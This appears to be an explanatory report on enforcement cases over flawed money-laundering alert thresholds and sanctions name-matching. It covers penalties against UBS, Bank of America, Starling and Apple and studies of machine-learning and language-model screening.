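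Under American law, FinCEN can impose up to $71,545 for each day a firm willfully lacks an adequate programme, and at least as much again for each suspicious transaction the firm willfully fails to report. UBS's breach lasted 1,642 days, so the daily penalties alone could have reached about $117 million. FinCEN imposed $125 million in August 2026. It did not publish a calculation, and the sum also covers poor checks on wealthy customers with ties to Russia and Latin America, so the software gap accounts for only part of it. Still, each month a firm delays fixing such a gap raises what it can owe by more than $2 million, even if no wires pass through the gap.

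### A fault and a fault left alone

Prompt repair is a weak defence for a firm that could have found the fault with a simple check. Commonwealth Bank quickly repaired an accidental fault in its reporting program once AUSTRAC asked. In the bank's favour, the court accepted that none of the breaches was deliberate, that no court had found similar conduct by the bank before, and that it had cooperated and made admissions early. The fault still cost the bank A$125 million. The bank had accepted that poor oversight was to blame for the gap, which lasted almost three years.

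The bank corrected the code that caused the account-monitoring fault, but it took another 13 months to restore monitoring on every account. The bank agreed that it should have investigated the effects and fixed the problem sooner. The court did not say how much of the A$100 million was for those 13 months.

Waiting until November 2023 to tell the regulator about the problem added 5 percent to Coinbase Europe's fine, about €1.5 million before the discount and €1 million after it. Managers knew by May that the problem could be serious, and colleagues in the group discussed in writing how the Irish regulator might react. In August the company sent the regulator a questionnaire that blamed its overdue alerts on fluctuations in customer numbers and transactions. The length of the breach also contributed to the severity rating. The configuration errors affected about a year of transactions under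 Irish law, but the regulator dated the breach from April 2021 to March 2025, when staff finished the re-check.

That is a small surcharge. The length of the breach lowered the average turnover used in the formula by including 2022 and 2023, which were much weaker years than 2021. If the breach had ended with the last correction in April 2022, the same method would have started from more than €500 million. But a shorter breach would probably have had a lower severity rating, so it is unclear whether the delay raised the fine overall.

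UBS's delay was much more expensive. Its second fine was nearly nine times the first, although it covered four and a half years and the first covered about 13. UBS had signed an order describing the gap, so it could not answer a charge of reckless disregard by arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gap as a whole. A firm might plausibly argue that about a label change in a payments department. FinCEN also faulted UBS for hiding the delay and making no meaningful attempt at a stopgap. It credited the firm for cooperating, though some of the firm's answers were late or incomplete.

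When it announced the fine, FinCEN said it expects firms to fix failures promptly, whether regulators, auditors or employees find them, and encouraged firms to discuss such problems with their regulators. Some UBS staff found problems and did not pass them on. The staff who discovered in late 2020 that the spreadsheet was undercounting knew that the error affected earlier reports, but UBS began a review only about two months later, after FINRA asked about it.

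The $125 million includes $48 million that UBS pays to FINRA, the SEC and the commodities trading regulator. FinCEN will waive up to another $15 million if UBS spends that much on an independent review of its controls and the resulting improvements.

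## Merrill Lynch and Bank of America: the alert score that left cases unread

At Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, monitoring software raised alerts and a second program scored them, but nobody investigated the ones that scored too low. At Commonwealth Bank, Coinbase Europe and UBS, by contrast, transactions escaped the checks meant for them. Merrill Lynch staff regularly sampled the low-scoring alerts, and from April 2020 at the latest the samples showed that some should have been reported to the authorities. The firm continued to leave low-scoring alerts outside those samples uninvestigated until December 2023.

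### Why banks leave alerts unread

Few payments are criminal, so even good monitoring software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank processes one million transactions, of which 1,000 are suspicious. Its software catches 90 percent of the suspicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It raises 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 is correct. Yet the software classifies 99 percent of all transactions correctly. A program that never raised an alert would classify 99.9 percent correctly while missing every suspicious transaction.

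If a share p of transactions is suspicious, the software catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share of alerts that are correct is then p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f). When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate f affects this share far more than the catch rate s does. In the example, catching all 1,000 suspicious transactions would raise the share of correct alerts only from 8.3 to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent.

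If each alert takes an analyst half an hour, the 10,890 alerts take about 5,400 hours, including about 5,000 on honest customers. At the same rates, a bank with 100 million transactions a month would need roughly 3,400 full-time analysts for this step alone. So every large bank suppresses alerts somehow. It can raise the thresholds in its detection rules so that fewer transactions trigger them, let a program close alerts automatically, or rank alerts by score and leave those below a cutoff unread.

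Suppose the bank scores its 10,890 alerts and investigates the top 2,000, which contain 700 of the 900 real cases. This saves four-fifths of the work, but the share of real cases the bank catches falls from 90 to 70 percent. The other 200 real cases are among the 8,890 alerts that nobody reads. American supervisors tolerate some misses, but the bank needs a sound reason for where it sets the cutoff.

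### A line at 20 points

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), issued on June 29, Bank of America used a program called Event Processor to decide which alerts its investigators saw. Merrill relied on the same program, although Merrill remained responsible for reporting suspicious activity in its accounts.

Event Processor collected alerts, which the bank called events, from automated monitoring systems and from employees' reports of suspicious activity. It grouped related events and gave each group a risk score. Groups that scored 20 or more became cases, and investigators considered whether each one called for a suspicious activity report (SAR). Nobody investigated lower-scoring groups for that purpose.

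A low score could rise if the systems detected further related events. But if a group had not become a case after 13 months, the program "retired" every event that was 13 months old and formed a new group from the rest.

Expiry of this kind favours criminals who space out their activity. Suppose a group's score is the sum of its events' points, and one customer sets off a 6-point event every five months. Any 13-month period contains at most three of these events, so the score never exceeds 18, however long the customer continues.

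The suspicious activity in the groups that Merrill should have investigated involved hundreds of millions of dollars. It included transfers with no apparent lawful purpose, large round sums, money moving to or from high-risk places, and cash transactions apparently split up to avoid reporting. Some of it took place in the accounts of people the firm had already filed reports on. An earlier report on the same person seems an obvious reason to read a new alert, whatever its score.

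### Sampling the alerts that nobody read

To learn what its filter misses, a bank has to examine alerts that the filter screened out. In below-threshold testing, it takes a random sample of alerts that scored too low for review, has investigators review them anyway, and counts how many would have led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Bank of America and Merrill did this regularly and called the resulting percentage the "SAR Yield".

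In the example above, an investigator who reads 300 of the 8,890 dropped alerts should find about seven real cases. That 2.3 percent yield suggests about 200 real cases among all the dropped alerts, though with so few cases in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 100 to 400. The bank would still have an estimate of its misses, which it could not get from closed cases above the line, however many it reviewed.

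The average yield can hide a serious fault. Suppose 300 of the dropped alerts concern the same pattern, such as repeated round-sum transfers abroad, and 120 of them are real. That pattern has a yield of 40 percent, higher than the 35 percent for the alerts the bank investigates. The other 8,590 dropped alerts yield only 0.9 percent. A random sample of 300 dropped alerts would include about ten from this pattern, four of them real, and a reviewer could easily miss what the four had in common. The bank therefore has to sample each type of alert separately.

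The SEC found something similar at Merrill. Throughout the period, the samples showed high estimated yields for certain groups scoring under 20 points, and in some instances these yields were higher than those of sampled groups scoring 20 or more. In those instances, the score did not put the likeliest cases first.

This weakens the most natural excuse, that the firm had too few investigators. In the example, reading the 300 round-sum alerts adds 15 percent to the work and 17 percent to the number of real cases found. A bank that could not hire anyone could read them in place of the 300 least promising alerts above the line and still find more real cases. The excuse is much stronger for the other 8,590 alerts, where investigators would have to read more than 100 to find one real case, compared with about three above the line. The SEC published no yields for Merrill, so it is impossible to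 tell how many of its unread groups resembled the round-sum alerts and how many resembled the rest.

In December 2023 the bank and Merrill lowered the threshold. They also reviewed groups that had scored below the old one, and Merrill filed numerous reports as a result. Lowering a threshold is imprecise because it sends investigators every group that scores between the old threshold and the new one, including kinds that rarely lead to a report. Giving more points to the patterns found in the samples would have been more precise, though it takes longer to design and test.

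### How a miss rate became a violation

A broker's duty to report, like a bank's, begins once it has reason to suspect a transaction. The SEC concluded from the samples that Merrill knew, suspected or had reason to suspect that investigating certain groups of alerts scoring under 20 points would lead to reports. Before the samples, the firm could have described its unread alerts as the unavoidable result of a reasonable filter, but it kept the filter even after it had figures showing which groups were wrongly excluded.

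A sample shows how often a group of alerts leads to a report, but the duty to report applies to particular transactions, and a sample does not by itself make any one of them suspicious. This is a good defence where yields are low, and it is hard to see how a bank could be at fault for leaving alerts unread at a yield of 0.9 percent. The defence is weak where the unread groups were likelier to need a report than the ones the firm investigated. The firm treated a 20-point score as reason enough to investigate, so an equally high chance of finding something should have been reason enough too.

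No court has tested this reasoning, because Merrill settled without admitting the findings. The SEC also did not specify what yield would require a firm to move its threshold. If samples from below the threshold yield 5 percent and cases above it yield 35 percent, a compliance officer still has to guess whether the 5 percent is tolerable.

The SEC found the violation "willful", which in this setting meant showing only that Merrill knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. FinCEN's test of reckless disregard or willful blindness is harder to meet.

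Merrill paid $7.5 million and accepted a censure. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026), the firm had failed to file hundreds of reports, so the penalty was between $7,500 and $75,000 per missing report. This was Merrill's third SEC case over missing reports since 2017. The firm had settled the second in July 2023, five months before the threshold was lowered. The SEC took into account Merrill's cooperation, the lower threshold and the review of old groups.

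### The parent bank's $1.2 billion

Bank of America itself received the larger penalties. The OCC's *Consent Order* of December 2024 found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should trigger an investigation, and found that the bank had not devoted enough resources to the investigations. The first finding matches the SEC's account of Event Processor, although the OCC did not name the program. The two findings are probably related, because a lower threshold produces more cases to investigate, which gives a bank that is short of investigators a reason to keep its threshold high.

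The bank neither admitted nor denied those findings, but it agreed to extensive fixes. It must document how it sets and adjusts its thresholds, test them periodically, and have independent reviewers validate the data, models, rules and filters. The reviewers must confirm that the system receives every account and transaction it is meant to cover. That check would have exposed the missing wires at UBS. Their reports to the board must list every instance in which a defect kept potentially suspicious activity from further review. The bank must manually check activity outside the automated systems. It must also hire outside consultants to judge whether its fixes work and to look for suspicious activity it never reported.

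In October 2026 the OCC fined the bank $750 million, the largest penalty in the agency's history. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), the bank had completed few of the significant steps its repairs required. More than a year after the 2024 order, it was still failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators, a failure it had known about for years. A gap in its transaction monitoring had also let through potential trade-based laundering. The OCC found that the system had not properly monitored trillions of dollars in transactions and that many reports were late.

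In 2026, the OCC's criticism of the bank's staffing was mostly about competence. It said the officer in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance and the staff lacked sufficient skills, the bank had not properly trained key people to recognise, investigate and report suspicious activity, and its auditors had missed long-standing problems that examiners later uncovered. Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that, in the Treasury's view, the bank put revenue first and kept compliance resources to a minimum. Treasury investigators also found that it relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to learn of suspicious activity that its own systems should have flagged. Relying on such tips in effect leaves below-threshold testing to outsiders, so the bank learns only about criminals whom someone else has already noticed.

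Three Treasury agencies announced the penalties on the same day, and together they total about $1.21 billion. FinCEN assessed $1.2 billion for failures between January 2018 and July 2025. According to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*, it credited $750 million of that amount to the OCC, so the bank owes the OCC $750 million and FinCEN the remaining $450 million. A separate sanctions settlement with OFAC adds $11.6 million. Adding the three announced figures gives $1.96 billion, which counts the $750 million twice.

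FinCEN also penalized Bank of America, which admitted to the agency that it had willfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act. It had made no such admission to the OCC in 2024. The bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026), including more than $1 billion involving priority risks such as Chinese money-laundering networks and fraud. A third party must now search for transactions that the bank never detected, and an independent reviewer will assess its monitoring, customer due diligence and data management.

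The amount of suspicious money does not explain the size of the fine. American Express's bank failed to identify and report about $13 billion in time, more than twice as much as Bank of America, yet the OCC fined it less than half as much in the same month. Bank of America is far larger, with about $2.7 trillion in assets, and had also been under an order to repair its programme since 2024. OCC head Jonathan Gould called the bank's "poor response" to the deficiencies "unacceptable".

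Bank of America told CNBC that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in making repairs. The penalties reduced its third-quarter earnings by about 17 cents a share. FinCEN's $1.3 billion penalty against TD Bank is still the largest it has imposed on any bank, according to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities*.

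Compliance officers have read the case as a warning about relying on monitoring technology without empowered investigators and proper oversight, according to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*. That reading fits the evidence on alerts, because the software flagged activity that nobody investigated. It fits the trade-based laundering less well, because a gap in the monitoring itself meant that investigators did not get the alerts they needed.

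### A program that closed the alerts

Community Federal Savings Bank in New York made the same kind of mistake at a much smaller scale. It has about $866 million in assets and acts as a "sponsor bank", providing accounts and payment services for financial technology companies that are not banks. Its partners include the money-transfer company Wise and the crypto company Crypto.com. Since 2020 its payments business has grown quickly relative to its size, and much of it is cross-border.

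Community Federal used an automated triage system, a program that decides which alerts a person will see and closes the rest. In its *Consent Order* with the bank, made public in May 2026, the OCC found flaws in the program's logic, data and methodology. As a result, the program closed alerts that should have gone to a person, and it auto-closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts it received. The bank had also failed to adapt its alert-generating software to the risks of its new business.

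The OCC published no exact percentage, and a high closure rate proves little by itself. In the base-rate example, a perfect triage program would close 9,990 of the 10,890 alerts, or 92 percent. A program that closed alerts at random could close the same number, but it would also close 92 percent of the real cases. Both programs would produce the same workload and monthly closure rate, so a manager has to read a sample of the closed alerts to tell them apart.

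Community Federal's controls were too weak to make that distinction. Its internal auditor missed the programme's weaknesses and left high-risk areas out of the audit. The OCC also criticised the bank's staffing and found that the bank did not understand what some customers did or why they were making their payments. Even if the triage program had passed on more alerts, an analyst would have had little to compare the payments with.

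The bank must now hire one consultant to assess the whole programme and another to look for suspicious activity it failed to report. The second review will include transactions whose alerts the program closed, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. The OCC imposed no fine and did not restrict the bank's growth, but it kept the right to take further action on the same facts. The bank said it had begun improving its controls well before the order and that the work was well under way. An agreement with the OCC in 2020 had already required the bank to plan for money-laundering risk, and five of the seven directors who signed the 2026 order had also signed that agreement.

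In Law360's *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* (2026), lawyers advise banks to validate their models and test their thresholds regularly, particularly when they add products or customers. Merrill's experience might seem to be an argument against this advice, because the SEC used the firm's own threshold tests to prove what it knew, while Community Federal tested badly and paid no fine.

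The comparison is less damaging than it looks, partly because a review by two consultants is a heavy burden for Community Federal, which has about one three-thousandth of Bank of America's assets. The OCC also counted Community Federal's weak independent testing among the deficiencies that together amounted to a programme violation. A firm that avoids testing in order not to know about problems also risks a finding of willful blindness. Still, knowing about a problem plainly makes it riskier to do nothing, as the OCC's finding that Bank of America "knew for years" shows. A sensible firm would decide, before it samples the unread cases, what yield will make it move the alert-score cutoff and who has to move it.

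### Whether a learned model would do better

If every bank has to suppress alerts, the best filter is the one that drops the fewest real cases for a given amount of work. Advocates of machine learning argue that a model trained on past cases does this better than rules and point scores set by hand. The best-known evidence comes from HSBC, which developed a monitoring system with Google. The system learns from a bank's past investigations and gives each customer a risk score based on their payments, connections and background details. Google put the system on sale in June 2023 and said that HSBC had found two to four times as many truly suspicious cases with over 60 percent fewer alerts. Jennifer Calvery, HSBC's head of financial crime compliance, has reported similar results.

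If these figures are right, the new system found two to four times as many real cases among 40 percent as many alerts, so the share of alerts worth reading rose at least fivefold and perhaps tenfold. The old system would also have found at most half of the suspicious activity in the accounts it watched, since the new one found at least twice as much. On that evidence, a bank that keeps its old rules because they are familiar is taking a risk.

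However, HSBC and Google both had an interest in good results, and they compared the two systems only with each other. No real bank knows how many of its customers are criminals, and the comparison leaves out suspicious cases that both systems missed. The bank therefore still needs to sample cases that score below the new system's alert threshold.

Researchers can count every criminal account that a detection system misses if they create the data themselves. In Project Hertha, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, and the Bank of England generated data on 1.8 million fictional bank accounts and 308 million transactions to test whether the operator of a payment system could help find accounts that criminals use. The operator sees payments between all banks but knows little about the people making them, whereas each bank knows its own customers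 but sees only its side of a payment.

The project's report, published in June 2025, found that the operator's analysis helped banks find 12 percent more illicit accounts. For crime patterns that were new to the models, the improvement was 26 percent. These are relative gains, so a bank that would have found 50 of 100 illicit accounts would find 56 with the operator's help. The BIS and the Bank of England presented the analysis as a supplement to the banks' own monitoring and found that it depends on feedback from the banks and on examples of known crime to learn from.

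Hertha therefore supports a narrower claim than HSBC's. It shows the value of a wider view of the payments, but it did not compare a model with investigators at a working bank. Simulated criminals also behave as their programmers imagined, which probably makes them easier to catch than real ones trying to avoid detection.

A model trained on past investigations can also miss the kinds of activity those investigations left out. Merrill's investigators never opened the groups under 20 points, so its case files contained almost no examples of suspicious activity among them. A model trained on those files would have had little basis for scoring such groups any higher, and if the training data counted every unread group as innocent, the model would have learned to treat them as innocent too. The new filter would then repeat the old filter's mistake with more confidence, and it would appear accurate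 when tested against the bank's own records.

Investigating a sample of the alerts below the threshold is the natural remedy, because the model can learn from cases that the old threshold would have left unread. A bank whose investigators read 300 dropped alerts a month would have 3,600 such examples after a year, and a running estimate of what it was missing.

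## Sanctions and watchlist matching: Apple, Starling Bank and TransUnion

A program that checks names against a sanctions list also needs a cut-off for how closely names must match, and a firm can be liable if the cut-off is too strict or too loose. If it is too strict, the program may miss a listed person, and OFAC can penalise the firm for dealing with that person without having to prove fault. If it is too loose, the program flags people whose names merely resemble one on the list. In one American case, a jury awarded more than $60 million to thousands of people flagged this way.

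### How a program compares two names

Screening programs usually find near matches by fuzzy matching. The program gives each pair of names a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert if the score reaches the cut-off. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff study, treats cut-offs from 80 to 95 as realistic. One common measure, edit distance, counts the fewest letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. Dividing that count by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

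Suppose a list names Abd al-Rahman Karimi, an invented man, and he applies for an account with a Turkish document that spells his first name Abdurrahman. Without spaces, hyphens and capitals, the two names are "abdalrahmankarimi" and "abdurrahmankarimi". Both have 17 letters and they differ in two, so the score is 100 × (1 − 2/17), or 88. An unrelated customer called Abd al-Rahman Karami differs from the listed man by only one letter and scores 94. A cut-off of 85 flags both customers, 90 flags only Karami, and 95 flags neither. No cut-off flags only the listed man, so the bank needs other facts, such as dates of birth, to tell the two apart.

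Other measures sort the words in a name alphabetically before comparing, or give more weight to the start of the name. These change the scores, but they can't separate two people with the same name. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name but have different fathers' names and national identity numbers. A rule-based program scored the pair at 0.98 out of 1.

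### Apple and the letters "d.o.o."

In February 2015, OFAC added a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o., and its majority owner to its sanctions list as drug traffickers. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store. Apple checked its developers against the new entries the same day, but its tool did not match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple attributed the failure to the difference in capitalization.

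An edit-distance program that counted differences in capitalization and dots would score this pair at 40. The notice also quotes the list entry in capitals, as "SIS D.O.O.", so the dots may have mattered too. The dots alone would lower the score to 70. Converting both names to lower case and deleting the punctuation makes them identical.

Apple could also have found SIS by its address, which matched the one OFAC had published, or by its owner, whose full name Apple had on file as an account administrator. But Apple screened only people registered as "developers". It found SIS in February 2017, after improving its tool, and stopped paying one company that had taken over SIS's apps, but kept paying another for months. In all, Apple made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps.

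### From strict liability to a penalty

Firms are strictly liable for sanctions violations, but the penalty varies. OFAC's enforcement guidelines set the base penalty according to whether the case was "egregious" (especially serious) and whether the firm reported it voluntarily.

| | Firm disclosed the violation | Firm did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to a cap | A fixed amount from a schedule, based on the transaction's size |
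| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

OFAC then raises or lowers the base amount according to factors such as recklessness, the harm done, the firm's record, its compliance programme and its cooperation.

The statutory maximum penalty for Apple was $74,331,860. OFAC found that Apple had disclosed the violations and that the case was not egregious, so the base penalty was half of the $1,152,868 that customers had paid for SIS's apps, or $576,434. OFAC counted Apple's size and experience, the benefit to SIS and the late payments against Apple. It counted in Apple's favour that the sums were small for the company, that it had no penalty in the previous five years, and that it answered questions promptly. The final penalty was $466,912, which is 19 percent below the base and less than 1 percent of the maximum.

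OFAC also found that Apple showed "reckless disregard" for sanctions requirements, the same test that FinCEN uses for willful violations. OFAC treated this as only one aggravating factor and still classed the case as non-egregious.

In a much more severe case, an American who had helped manage four Syrian property companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $3,777,000 for 20 apparent violations, which OFAC (2026) judged egregious and not self-disclosed. That is $188,850 per violation, half the usual maximum of $377,700.

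Bank of America's settlement in October 2026 falls between these two. The bank paid $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations, or about $24,600 each. OFAC judged the case non-egregious, but the bank had voluntarily disclosed only 62 of the violations, according to *October 13, 2026* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions. The settlement equals the base penalty, with no reduction for corrective measures or cooperation. The transactions were worth about $14.8 million, so if the bank had disclosed all of them, the base penalty would have been at most $7.4 million. The broker TradeStation paid $1,110,661 for 481 self-disclosed violations, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). TradeStation's transactions may also have been smaller, so disclosure probably explains only part of the gap.

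Most of Bank of America's violations arose because in 2021 it automated the choice of intermediary banks for cross-border payments, using a directory bought from a vendor. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the directory still contained banks that OFAC had blocked, and over three years 403 payments worth $14.3 million went to or through them. The bank screened these payments, but some went through before it had updated its filter, and analysts wrongly cleared others as false alarms. A suppression rule then released any payment whose alert exactly matched one that an analyst had already cleared, so a single wrong decision could clear every later payment that triggered the same alert.

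Two of the bank's other faults also had little to do with how well it compared names. Its system gave low or medium priority to customers whose name and date of birth exactly matched a blocked person's, and three such customers made 31 transactions before the bank corrected the ranking. In 2023 a vendor's mistake left the bank's copy of the sanctions list out of date for five weeks. The bank noticed only in July, about a month after another American bank stopped one of the payments that the first bank had let through.

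The bank had known since March 2022 that blocked banks were in its directory, but it ran only one narrow review of past payments. It found the full extent of the problem only after OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025, and OFAC criticised its piecemeal answers. In 2014 the bank had paid $16.6 million in another sanctions case. OFAC said then that the bank had failed for more than two years to deal adequately with a known weakness in a screening tool.

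### Starling Bank checked 39 names out of 3,088

Starling, a British app-based bank, compared its customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the British sanctions list, or about 1 percent. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, a wrong setting limited the comparison to listed people with British citizenship or residence. The setting was in place from July 2017, when Starling had few customers, until January 2023, when it had about 3.5 million.

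In March 2021 the FCA told Starling in writing that the bank was screening only against people known to live in Britain or have links to it, and that it had given little reason for accepting the risk. Starling did not fix the gap for almost two years, yet the notice calls the setting a misconfiguration that the bank discovered in January 2023.

From July 2022 to the end of January 2023, Starling's system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. When the bank corrected the setting and screened all its customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. The earlier lack of alerts should have been a clear warning, but the bank had no regular report on alert numbers. It had also never formally tested the system, at launch or later.

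Rechecking customers took two weeks, but checking old payments took 16 months because Starling had been screening payments with a tool designed for customers. Four million payments produced nearly 796,000 alerts, about one for every five payments, and the review found a number of potential sanctions breaches. At least one listed person had opened an account.

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, about £12 million less than it would have without the settlement discount. The fine also covers 54,359 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The FCA does not enforce sanctions law itself, so it did not have to prove that Starling dealt with any particular listed person. It applied a programme standard and found that the bank had not taken reasonable care to organise its controls.

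### TransUnion and the consumers it flagged as possible terrorists

In 2002 the credit bureau TransUnion began selling lenders an add-on to its credit reports that checked whether a consumer was on OFAC's list. The software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth. If a consumer's name matched or was close to one on the list, the report carried a warning that the consumer was a "potential match".

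In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the warning and refused to sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it instead. Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". He represented a class of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of warning and who had asked TransUnion for their files during about seven months of 2011.

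TransUnion had already lost a similar case. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of willful violation. The company had linked a woman born in 1944 to a listed woman born in 1971, an error it would have caught by comparing their birth years.

The jury in Ramirez's case also found the violations willful. It awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages, close to the legal maximum of $1,000, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of about $60 million. An appeals court lowered the punitive damages, reducing the total to about $40 million.

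In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the class could not sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent the reports of only 1,853 members to potential lenders during the period at issue. The Court found that these people had suffered a concrete harm similar to defamation. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true, but the Court held that a misleading label was harmful enough. The other 6,332 members had a false warning in their files that no lender had seen. The majority compared this to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer, and held that the mere risk that TransUnion might send the warning out later was not enough for damages.

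Class members had also complained about how TransUnion told them of the warnings, but only Ramirez could sue on those claims. The dissenting judges argued that Congress had given consumers these rights and that a violation was enough to bring a case.

The ruling reduced the damages for name-only matching without approving the practice, since a bureau owes federal damages only for false matches that reach someone else. At the appeals court's figure of about $4,900 each, the 1,853 people would have received some $9 million, compared with $40 million for the whole class. Firms therefore owe almost no federal damages for false alarms they keep internal, but they commit a violation if they miss a true match and a payment goes through.

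In November 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an advisory opinion that matching by name alone is not a reasonable procedure under the Act. The Bureau withdrew it in May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. The statute has not changed on this point and the *Cortez* decision still stands, so a credit bureau that relies on names alone can lose in court, although it no longer contradicts the Bureau's published view. OFAC gave similar advice in the Apple notice, recommending that companies use addresses and other identifying details as well as names.

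Customers whom a bank flags by mistake have much less protection. The accuracy rule applies to companies that sell reports on consumers, and a bank that screens its own customers is not normally one of them. The main sanctions statute also shields firms from lawsuits over what they do in good faith to comply with it.

### Language models on the same task

A language model may have learned that "Int'l" means "International", or that two streets with similar names are in different parts of a city. Allen and Hatfield tested whether this helps with matching, using 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They compared each entry with itself, with something unrelated, and with two harder variants written by GPT-4o, one that should match and one that should not. This made 2,756 comparisons in total. For "Havin Bank Limited", the matching variant was "Havin Bank Ltd"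 and the false one was "Haven Banking Co."

On average, four large models raised 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more true matches. Four smaller models found as many matches and cut false alarms by 80 percent. Part of the models' advantage came from weaknesses in the fuzzy methods that a programmer can fix without AI. On raw text the models found 40 percent more true matches, but converting everything to lower case, removing punctuation and expanding abbreviations cut this lead to about 17 percent. Those fixes would also have let Apple's tool match "SIS DOO".

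A large model took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. At that speed, a model would need 75 minutes to compare one new customer with 10,000 list entries. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade, in which a fuzzy score below 45 counts as no match, a score above 98 counts as a match, and only the pairs in between go to the model. This cut the time by 45 percent, and by about 73 percent with the fastest large model, at almost the same accuracy. They measured computing time but did not estimate how much work the models would save analysts.

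The study left out the hardest part of the problem. It did not test people's names, and all ten of its countries use the Latin alphabet, while many people on sanctions lists have names from Arabic, Russian, Chinese or Farsi. Newer models now outperform the ones it tested.

Smith and colleagues tested programs on 755,540 pairs of records that analysts at OpenSanctions, a sanctions data provider, had compared. Their main measure, F1, combines recall (the share of true matches a program finds) with precision (the share of its claimed matches that are correct). The rule-based program scored 91.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 99.0 percent. About a third of the pairs were matches by construction, which raised all the scores.

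A high F1 score can be misleading in sanctions work because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. The rule-based program missed only 0.6 percent of true matches, but about one in six of the matches it reported was wrong. A small open model missed 0.7 percent and made far fewer false matches. After the researchers optimised its instructions, its F1 score rose from 97.8 to 98.2 percent, but the share of true matches it missed rose from 0.7 to 2.1 percent.

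The most realistic test, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, November 2026), used 12,200 artificial bank customer records, 1,200 of which represented real people on the British and EU sanctions lists, often under altered names. A fuzzy name-matching program with a cut-off of 85 found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69 percent of those with an Arabic name in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman. In total it missed 83 of the 1,200, and nobody would have reviewed them because they raised no alert.

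Three open models then decided which alerts to clear under a written bank policy. They wrongly cleared between 1.5 and 2.2 percent of the listed people who had raised an alert. But they sent far fewer innocent customers for further review than a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the birth dates conflicted. The rule sent 298 of 1,653 innocent customers for review, and the best model sent seven.

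At first the models' miss rates seemed to be within two percentage points of the rule's, the limit Huyut had set beforehand. Huyut then found that a programming mistake had given 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule had correctly cleared them under the policy. Without these 21, the rule missed nobody, and no model met the limit.

The models also made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek's model tended to treat small differences in birth dates as conflicts, which the policy prohibited, and this accounted for 20 of its 21 misses. Google's Gemma treated reordered or mistyped names as different names. Alibaba's Qwen usually judged the name and date correctly but cleared the alert anyway. Huyut suggests using a rule to compare the dates and a model to judge only the names, and drawing the sample for human review from the alerts the model clears. Huyut did not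 test that combination, and used mid-sized models with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger ones may do better.

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes another safeguard, which the company uses when merging its own records. One model proposes a decision, a second looks for reasons to reject it, and staff settle any disagreement. The models caught a false match between council members in two Austrian villages, Schlins and Schruns, that a conventional program had given a match score of 0.97. But some models also struggled to recognise that a defence minister could later become prime minister. If both models make the same error, they agree and staff never see the case.

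### Whether better matching would change liability

A more accurate model would reduce the number of violations, but strict liability would still apply to each one that remained. The more immediate gain is lower labour costs. Suppose a bank gets 48,000 alerts a year, ten of them real, and each review costs $25. The number of alerts is Starling's, and the other figures here are invented. A model that clears 90 percent of the false alarms saves about $1.1 million a year. If it also wrongly clears 2 percent of the real alerts, the bank misses an average of one listed person every five years. If that person makes ten payments with a base penalty of $10,000 each, the expected cost is $20,000 a year.

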